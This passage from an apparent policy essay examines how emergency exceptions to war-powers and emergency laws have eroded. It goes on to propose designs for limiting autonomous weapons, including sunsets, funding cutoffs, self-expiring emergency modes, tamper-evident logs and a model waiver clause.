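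More use isn't necessarily worse. With the lower threshold, the official stops 23 more real threats, worth 2,300 units, but also acts on 327 more false alarms. If each false alarm harms other people by more than about 7 units, the lower threshold does more harm than good. Firing an interceptor at a flock of birds might do less harm than that, while firing one at an airliner could outweigh all the benefits in the table. The official has no selfish reason to care about this harm unless the penalty for misuse reflects it.

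Gross's own proposal for emergencies uses a similar idea. He would keep the rules strict and let officials break them openly in an extreme case. The public would then approve or punish what they did. Because officials could not be sure of approval, they would still have a reason not to break the rules. In the model, this uncertainty keeps *c* high.

Some evidence from other emergencies supports the same conclusion. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that basic human rights suffered more in natural disasters where governments could declare a state of emergency more easily. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that governments were more likely to act unlawfully during the pandemic where emergency provisions were more permissive. The risk was also higher where the rule of law was better, which the model would not predict. Perhaps governments in those countries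 had more rules to break. Both studies compare countries, so they only indirectly support a claim about officers and weapons.

The model treats *c* as fixed, but officials who turn out to be right rarely get into trouble. It also leaves out the blame for doing nothing, which an officer may fear more than the blame for a false alarm. Nor does it account for fear, which can inflate the estimate of *p*, or for an enemy who creates false alerts on purpose. The official may also learn that nobody punishes misuse, in which case *c* falls with each use.

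That last effect makes the number of decisions very important. Suppose, for illustration, that each unpunished use lowers *c* by 5 percent. After 45 uses, *c* would fall from 20 to just under 2. Presidents would take more than fifty years to reach 45 uses at the rate of their 38 reports of actual or imminent hostilities up to 2019, while a crew defending a base against drones five times a day would take nine days.

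### How weapons differ from wars

A president usually has at least hours to consider a strike and has lawyers to consult, while a gun crew may have seconds and nobody to ask. The crew probably understands the radar better than a president would, but it knows less about the policy behind the rule, and its members' lives may depend on the decision. Few people in that position would give much weight to the long-term effects of a precedent.

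An exception for a weapon can also become the default setting, as it did on the hypothetical ship in the strait. A president has to order each new campaign, but a gun stays in automatic mode until somebody switches it off.

In some future systems, software might detect the emergency before any person does. DiNapoli discusses the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that the Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters, and asks what would happen if it left its assigned mission to deal with an imminent threat to the crewed plane. He poses this as a question about the human's role in the loop and does not report that the aircraft can do it. If it could, nobody would claim an exception at the time, because engineers would have defined "imminent" months earlier.

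That is less alarming than it sounds, because people can write the conditions down in advance. Ruhl notes that under the Articles of Confederation, a state could fight without Congress's consent if the danger was "so imminent as not to admit of a delay". Software can measure how imminent a threat is. For example, a ship's gun might fire without approval only at objects that are approaching at more than 200 meters per second and will arrive within 15 seconds. A tired officer can convince himself that a distant aircraft is an imminent threat, but he would have to change those limits for the gun to fire at it without approval. If someone raises the time limit from 15 seconds to 60, the system can record who did it and when. By contrast, the meaning of "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution was narrowed without any change to the text.

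Computers also remove one of the pressures Volokh identified. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* explains that a detailed, case-by-case rule may not last because people find it burdensome and make mistakes applying it. Software can apply a complicated rule thousands of times with almost no extra effort, but this helps only when sensors can measure what the rule depends on. Sensors can easily measure speed and distance, but detecting whether a man with a rifle is trying to surrender is much harder, so coded conditions suit missile defense far better than attacks on people.

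Weapons can automatically log every use, including the sensor data the crew saw, which makes it harder for anyone to change their account later. The log is useful only if someone outside the unit reads it and can act on it. In Iran, officials reportedly ignored their own software's warnings about old intelligence.

Military discipline is a further advantage. A fleet commander can order every ship to return its guns to manual control after an attack and relieve a captain who does not comply. Nobody can give a president that kind of order. But commanders can use discipline to enforce whatever they want. If the commander would rather lose a few friendly drones than a ship, crews will leave the guns in automatic mode, and a sailor who insists on the stricter rule may be disciplined instead.

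### Program waivers

The war-powers record is a fairly good guide to program waivers. "Urgent military need" can be interpreted as broadly as "imminent threat", senior officials apply it under pressure, and most of their reasons will be secret. The most likely pattern is few waivers in peacetime and a burst of them in the next major war. After that war, waivers would be easier to get because officials would compare each new request with those they had already granted.

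There are two reasons to expect less erosion than in the case of war. First, waivers should be rare enough for members of Congress to examine each one, and Congress already requires notice of them. Second, the deputy secretary can refuse a request without overcoming a veto. However, a low number of waivers would not be very reassuring, since a service can avoid asking for one by claiming that its weapon is exempt.

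### Exemptions for defensive weapons

These exemptions are the most likely to widen unnoticed, as people interpret "defending" more and more broadly. An exemption for a weapon that protects a ship could expand to cover the convoy around it, and then a whole strait. Someone could next argue that the best way to defend the strait is to destroy launchers on the shore before they fire. Each step has a reasonable argument for it, but the last one turns a defensive weapon into an offensive one.

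Much of the growth will also be justified. If attacks come faster and in larger numbers, more weapons will need to respond without waiting for a person, and Posner and Vermeule would be right to call that adaptation. The risk to people stays fairly low while the targets are incoming missiles and drones. It rises sharply once the targets are crewed boats, vehicles or launch sites, even though a military service could still describe all of these as equipment.

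### Approval of single engagements

The history of the War Powers Resolution is least useful here, because erosion would not need a legal opinion or a new theory of the Constitution. It could happen in a few weeks, on one ship or along one stretch of front, as crews found that automatic mode kept them alive and that nobody objected to its use. Because the change would be local and informal, it might stay within one unit, and a commander who noticed it could reverse it in a day.

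Approval rules for interception could hold up better than the 60-day limit has, provided commanders want them to, because the conditions are measurable, interceptions are frequent enough to study, and the people involved have to obey orders. The outlook is worse for attacks on people, because nobody can yet reduce the decision to a few numbers and lost communications give commanders a standing reason to act without approval.

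## Designs that could resist erosion

Presidents were able to stretch the War Powers Resolution mainly because Congress had never defined "hostilities" and nothing happened automatically when the sixty days ran out. Better drafting can close gaps like these, and engineers can build some limits into weapons. Governments have already tried several of these designs, but officials have usually found a way around them that the drafters had not considered.

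### Closed definitions

A closed definition sets conditions that an outsider can check, in place of a word that officials can interpret. In July 2019 Senator Mitt Romney asked the State Department's acting legal adviser, Marik String, what the Trump administration understood "hostilities" to mean. String said he could discuss that only in a closed session, as Hathaway recounts in the collection by Bridgeman and colleagues.

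Senators Mike Lee, Chris Murphy and Bernie Sanders introduced the National Security Powers Act in 2021. It would have defined hostilities as almost any use of lethal force by or against American forces, including remote and intermittent force. Protect Democracy's *The Bipartisan and Bicameral Congressional Push to Rebalance National Security Powers* concludes that under this bill or its House companion, Obama would "without doubt" have needed authorization for Libya.

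Hathaway would define "hostilities" as "armed conflict" or a clear and present danger of one. She admits that presidents might then read "armed conflict" narrowly, but thinks their lawyers would resist. Soldiers have legal immunity for killing in an armed conflict, but could face murder charges if there isn't one. The boat strikes suggest that she is at least partly right. In October 2025 the administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and a month later an official said that the strikes were not hostilities. Under Hathaway's definition, telling Congress that there was an armed conflict would have started the 60-day clock.

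When a rule strictly defines one term, officials can rely on another that it leaves open. Congress ordered Trump to leave the Iran war in June 2026 but, according to Lawfare, exempted forces needed to defend the United States or "an ally or partner" from "imminent attack", without defining "imminent".

Closed definitions can also be too narrow or too broad. The list of emergencies in section 2(c) of the War Powers Resolution omits the rescue of Americans abroad, which most people would probably want a president to attempt. By contrast, the Yemen resolution that Trump vetoed in 2019 counted refueling another country's aircraft in flight as hostilities, and Hathaway notes that many people thought this would cripple cooperation with allies.

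### Sunsets and the National Emergencies Act

A sunset is a date on which a permission ends unless someone renews it, and who can renew it matters a great deal.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could originally end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, but *INS v. Chadha* removed that power. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency declaration at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress could not override him, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts.

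The annual sunset survived *Chadha*, but the president who uses the emergency powers can also renew them with a short notice. By February 2026 presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the act, and more than half were still in effect, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Jimmy Carter declared the oldest, over Iran, in November 1979. Presidents have renewed it every year since. The latest renewal listed in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) was the forty-sixth, in November 2025.

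The act also requires each house of Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Congress became lax even about the oversight powers it still had.

A yearly decision that always comes out the same way is a weak check, but this does not mean that presidents abused the act 46 times over Iran. Most of the long-running emergencies support economic sanctions, and Congress might well have approved them if asked.

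*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) describes a more doubtful case. Trump declared an emergency over insufficient energy production on his first day back in office in January 2025. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration was trying to block wind power. Trump renewed the emergency a year later without further explanation. Diamond works for an environmental law center and is not a neutral observer, but trying to block wind farms is hard to reconcile with an energy shortage.

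Diamond also explains why courts have trouble limiting emergency powers. Nearly a hundred of these powers require only that the president declare an emergency. The Supreme Court could strike down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026 because the law he relied on did not authorize tariffs. When the declaration is the only condition, a judge has almost nothing to compare it with. A weapons waiver would have the same flaw if the Secretary of Defense only had to declare an urgent need.

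Sunset clauses have worked better when renewal requires a new law. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, had an expiry date. In 2015 Congress renewed it only after ending the bulk collection. In March 2020 the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on terms, and the power lapsed.

The Brennan Center wants national emergencies to work in a similar way, ending after about 30 days unless Congress approves them and requiring another vote for each renewal. Inaction by Congress would then end an emergency instead of letting it continue, but this might not change many outcomes. Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that the Congressional Budget Office, reviewing a bill to reform the act, expected Congress to approve most future emergencies. The office also thought presidents might declare fewer or shorter emergencies.

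### Ending the money with the permission

Several proposals cut off funding when a permission expires, because a president can otherwise let the deadline pass and carry on.

In 2011 Hathaway and Bruce Ackerman, another Yale law professor, proposed that every new authorization of force should last two years unless Congress chose a different period. If Congress did not renew an authorization, House and Senate rules would bar further money for the war, except for one year of funding for an orderly withdrawal. The Constitution already forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time.

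Hathaway gives three reasons why Congress seldom uses its control of spending. The Pentagon's budget combines a war with everything else, the president can veto a restriction, and opponents accuse members of abandoning the troops. An automatic funding cutoff would help especially with the last problem, since members would have set the date before any troops were under fire.

Her proposal with Ackerman covers wars that Congress has authorized. The 2021 Senate bill and its House companion would also have cut off money for unauthorized wars. According to the Office of Rep. Jim McGovern, one of the House sponsors, the cutoff would take effect automatically after a set number of days. Just Security reports that neither bill has received a vote.

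A shorter bill from July 2026 (Office of Rep. John Larson, 2026) would bar any federal money for hostilities "in contravention of" the War Powers Resolution. It leaves "hostilities" undefined, so a president who claims that hostilities have ended can also claim that the bar does not apply. The bill also exempts responses to an "imminent attack" on the United States, its forces, or any "ally or partner". The United States has partners throughout the Gulf, so a president could probably have claimed that exemption for much of the Iran war.

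Funding cutoffs have a better record than deadlines alone. In 1973 Congress barred money for combat in Indochina after August 15, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. Congress later barred aid to rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but officials in the Reagan White House secretly supplied them, partly with profits from arms sales to Iran. The scandal led to criminal trials, while no president's lawyers have been tried for misreading "hostilities", the term that triggers the War Powers Resolution's deadline.

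An official who spends money that Congress has not provided may be committing a crime. Prosecutors, who work for the president, have apparently never used that law. Still, the threat falls on budget officials, who have much less to gain from a war than the president does.

In a real emergency, money could run out while troops are still fighting. Funds for withdrawal reduce this danger but do not help if the troops need to stay.

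### Rising majorities

Congress might renew an emergency out of habit, so Ackerman proposed in 2004 that each renewal should need more votes than the last. Section 37 of South Africa's constitution has a milder version of this rule.

| Stage | Ackerman's proposal | South Africa, section 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | One to two weeks | Up to 21 days |
| First extension | Majority, for two months | Majority of all members, for up to three months |
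| Second extension | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| Third extension | 70 percent | 60 percent |
| Later extensions | 80 percent each time | 60 percent each time |

If all 435 members of the House of Representatives voted, Ackerman's stages would require 218, 261, 305 and finally 348 votes. Presidents would need the opposing party's support to keep an emergency going, which would give them a reason to use their powers in ways that party could accept.

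South Africa's rule is hard to judge because no government has declared an emergency under it. When the coronavirus arrived in March 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote in parliament. It lasted about two years. One defense of this choice is that a state of disaster, unlike a state of emergency, does not allow the government to suspend constitutional rights. But the case also shows that a strict rule can lose its effect if a looser one applies to many of the same situations. The Pentagon could similarly classify a weapon as exempt when a waiver would be hard to renew.

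Requiring rising majorities is also risky in a long and genuine emergency. At the 80 percent stage, 21 senators could end the emergency powers, and some might do so to extract a favor. In the United States, a later majority could also repeal a statute that required 80 percent, so only a constitutional amendment would make the requirement secure.

### Review soon after use

When there is no time for anyone outside to approve an action, someone can still review it within days. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, works this way for wiretaps aimed at spies and terrorists. Normally the government needs an order from a special court. In an emergency:

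1. The attorney general may authorize the wiretap if there is no time to get an order and the facts would support one.
2. The attorney general must inform a judge at once and apply for an order within seven days.
3. If the judge refuses, the wiretap must stop. The government generally may not use what it learned in court, or use information about Americans for any other purpose, unless someone's life or safety is at risk.

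The last rule makes the review effective, because an official who misuses the exception loses what the misuse gained.

Attorneys general used this exception far more after September 11, 2001. By early 2003 John Ashcroft had approved more than 170 emergency requests, over three times as many as his predecessors had in 23 years. The danger had also grown, so the increase is weak evidence of erosion. The court has refused very few applications of any kind, perhaps because lawyers prepare them carefully or because judges are easy to satisfy.

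The worst failure happened outside FISA's emergency exception. Beginning in October 2001, George W. Bush had the National Security Agency intercept some Americans' international communications without going to the FISA court. The public learned of it four years later. Officials argued that FISA was too slow, though the exception already allowed them to start surveillance before applying to the court.

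This kind of review would suit emergency waivers for weapons, but it would need a different penalty from a judge barring the government from using a recording. Since a missile strike can't be undone, the penalty would have to restrict future action, for example by suspending the waiver or the official's power to sign another. In the threshold model, that would raise the penalty the official expects for misuse.

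### An emergency mode that switches itself off

Suppose an officer at a base under drone attack turns on an emergency mode. For ten minutes, the base's guns may fire without approval at uncrewed aircraft that fly below 500 meters and come within three kilometers. After that, the guns need a person's approval again. The time limit would prevent the failure on the hypothetical ship in the strait, where the crew left the gun in automatic because nothing turned it off.

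A crew could evade the time limit by pressing the button repeatedly. With 72 presses, it could keep the base in emergency mode for a whole twelve-hour shift, much as presidents renew national emergencies. To prevent this, the software could require an officer at another headquarters to approve every press after the second.

A fixed timer could also expire during an attack. To prevent this, the software could keep automatic mode on while it is tracking a qualifying target, and start the ten-minute countdown only when none remain. An enemy could then keep the guns in automatic mode by sending a cheap drone every few minutes. But the base would actually be under attack, and the limits on area and target type would still protect an airliner passing overhead.

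Militaries have long experience with landmines that switch themselves off. A 1996 treaty protocol requires at least 90 percent of antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. The United States scattered more than 100,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that US test results implied about a dozen failures, but a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait found nearly 2,000. A software timer is easier to test than a fuse lying in sand, but the military should still measure how often it fails in the field.

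### Two people and a log

The US Air Force requires two officers in a missile launch center to turn their keys together, and normally a second crew elsewhere must do the same. No American crew has ever launched a nuclear missile without orders. But the rule restrains only the crews, because the president can order a launch alone.

Two-person release works best when each person checks independently. If each catches half of all mistakes, together they catch three-quarters, but if the second simply trusts the first, together they catch only half. Two people relying on the same outdated database entry for the school in Minab might both have approved the strike. Two-person release also takes time and needs a second qualified person, who may be dead or out of contact. It is therefore better suited to turning on an emergency mode than to approving each interception.

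A tamper-evident log adds almost no delay in an emergency. Software adds to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code. If someone later changes the explanation in one entry, that entry's code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. An outside inspector who already holds a copy of the latest code can detect the change. The weapon can send its codes whenever a link is available, so it doesn't have to wait for one before acting.

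Web browsers already rely on public logs like this to check the certificates that prove a website's identity. In 2015 Google found in one of these logs that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. After further problems, Google stopped its browser from trusting Symantec's certificates, a penalty that the log alone could not have imposed.

A log cannot show that an entry was true when someone made it, and a crew can switch the log off. The log also needs to identify who gave permission. In June 2026 Representative Ronny Jackson proposed a test of technologies for proving which human authorized a "consequential" action, according to papers from the House Armed Services Committee. His amendment would allow but not require the Pentagon to run the test.

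### Five seconds to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The group cites two studies suggesting that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. One of the studies tested drivers in automated cars. Recognizing a road hazard is a different task from telling a missile from a friendly jet, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

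The group's main example is the Patriot air-defense system in the 2003 Iraq war. A Patriot crew with less than ten seconds to decide shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard. The Army then kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before firing. Soon after, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realizing that they would then fire automatically, and a Patriot killed an American Navy pilot.

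The group argues that an operator cannot really override the machine in ten seconds or less, yet its own minimum is five seconds. A visible five-second countdown might have saved the Navy pilot by showing the officer that a launch was coming, but it seems less likely to have saved the Tornado.

The proposal might not have applied to either Patriot accident, because it excludes "time-critical defensive systems", and the Patriot is probably one. Some exclusion is necessary, because a missile flying at 1,000 meters per second covers five kilometers in five seconds.

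It also includes a waiver that would let operational commanders set the minimum aside when a mission made it necessary, provided someone notified Congress. The group does not define necessity or say when a waiver would end, so a commander could apparently sign one for a whole campaign. This is looser than the directive's waiver for urgent military need, which only the deputy secretary can grant.

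Even without a waiver, the five-second standard is easy to meet. The Israeli officers who said they spent about twenty seconds on each target in Gaza would have met it. The group accepts that time is not enough without training and a clear display. The standard's main achievement would be to make human approval the default, so that the military had to justify removing it. In a June letter to the armed services committees, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and two other groups asked for "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", without naming a number. That wording better describes what an operator needs, but an inspector could not check compliance by timing the decision.

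### A model clause and four evasions

A short clause can combine several of these designs. Suppose Congress has required a person to approve each specific target of an autonomous weapon, with a separate exemption for intercepting incoming missiles and drones. The waiver might read:

1. The Secretary of Defense may waive human approval for one named weapon in one mapped area if an enemy has launched an attack on the United States or its forces, the attack is still under way, and people cannot approve targets in time to stop it.
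2. Past attacks and expected attacks do not count. This law applies however low the risk to American forces.
3. Waivers may be in force for no more than ten days in any twelve months against the same enemy. A truce does not restore days already used.
4. Only an act of Congress that names the weapon, the area and the enemy may allow more time, up to sixty days at once. Without one, no official may spend money on further use.
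5. The weapon must keep a tamper-evident log. Within seven days of each waiver, the Pentagon's inspector general must decide from the log and other evidence whether the attack met the first condition. If it did not, the waiver ends, and the Secretary may not sign another for a year.

The second sentence rules out the administration's argument for the boat strikes, that the force posed little risk to those using it. A drone crew thousands of miles from danger would need a waiver just as a ship's crew would. But the clause does not stop an official from claiming that a person approved every target by selecting "missile launchers" before takeoff. To prevent that, the main rule has to define what counts as a specific target.

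The militant commander asleep in the farmhouse would not trigger this clause, because his last attack ended three months ago and his next has not begun. A claim that Iran has threatened Americans since 1979 would not trigger it either. But in a real war, an enemy may fire something every day, which would meet the condition every day and leave the ten-day limit as the only restraint. An official might also use one drone fired at a ship to justify a hunt along an entire coast, since the clause doesn't limit the size of the mapped area.

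The clause counts the days on which a waiver is in force, so a pause does not reset the limit and nobody has to decide whether a ceasefire has ended hostilities. The same method would have ended Trump's sixty days in the Iran war on July 31, whatever he called the new fighting. He could still have tried to get around the limit by naming a different enemy, such as an Iran-backed militia.

The Secretary cannot renew the waiver alone, which prevents a repeat of the 46 notices on Iran. Congress can still renew it by habit, perhaps in a paragraph of the annual defense bill that few members read. No clause can prevent that, but naming the weapon, the area and the enemy at least lets voters see what their representatives approved.

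The fifth sentence also has a weakness, because the president can dismiss the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025. Giving the decision to a congressional committee instead would conflict with *Chadha*, and judges have been reluctant to second-guess military action. The clause also does not address people who approve targets without really checking them.

### The objection to a rigid rule

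Alexander Hamilton warned in *Federalist* No. 25 against "restrictions that cannot be observed". He thought leaders would break such rules in a real emergency, and that each breach would become a precedent for others with less excuse. For example, if a weapon's emergency use had to end after ten days unless Congress approved it, a president facing a surprise attack would be unlikely to recall a useful weapon on the eleventh day because Congress had not voted.

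One reply is that flexible rules also produce precedents. The meaning of "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution narrowed over fifty years without requiring an open breach. An open breach, which Gross prefers, is at least easier to notice. But it is better only if someone can and will punish it, and Trump faced no legal penalty for ignoring the order to withdraw from the Iran war.

Strict rules can also lead to deaths. In the earlier example of a war that seems a week away, the model clause would keep the Navy from using its drones without human approval until the enemy had launched an attack. The first missiles might kill sailors whom the drones could have saved. Supporters of the clause can answer that the Navy could still intercept those missiles automatically and could attack the launchers if a person approved each attack. A week may also be long enough to ask Congress, which authorized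 force within a week of the September 11 attacks. But interception sometimes fails, and jamming might make individual approval impossible, so sailors could still die. Supporters would have to accept that risk to avoid letting a machine choose whom to attack in a war that might otherwise not have happened.

Waxman, writing in the collection by Bridgeman and colleagues, objects more broadly. He doubts that one statute can sensibly govern everything from cyber operations to drone strikes, and he fears that new limits would make enemies doubt America's willingness to fight. He would rather Congress use hearings and spending bills. The model clause partly avoids his objection because it covers only one kind of weapon and leaves the president free to fight with all the others. An enemy might still plan around the ten days, especially if the United States had come to depend on weapons that need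 no approval.

A war might also begin with an attack on Washington that left Congress unable to vote. The model clause would need an exception for that case, like the one in the War Powers Resolution, and someone would have to decide when Congress could meet again.
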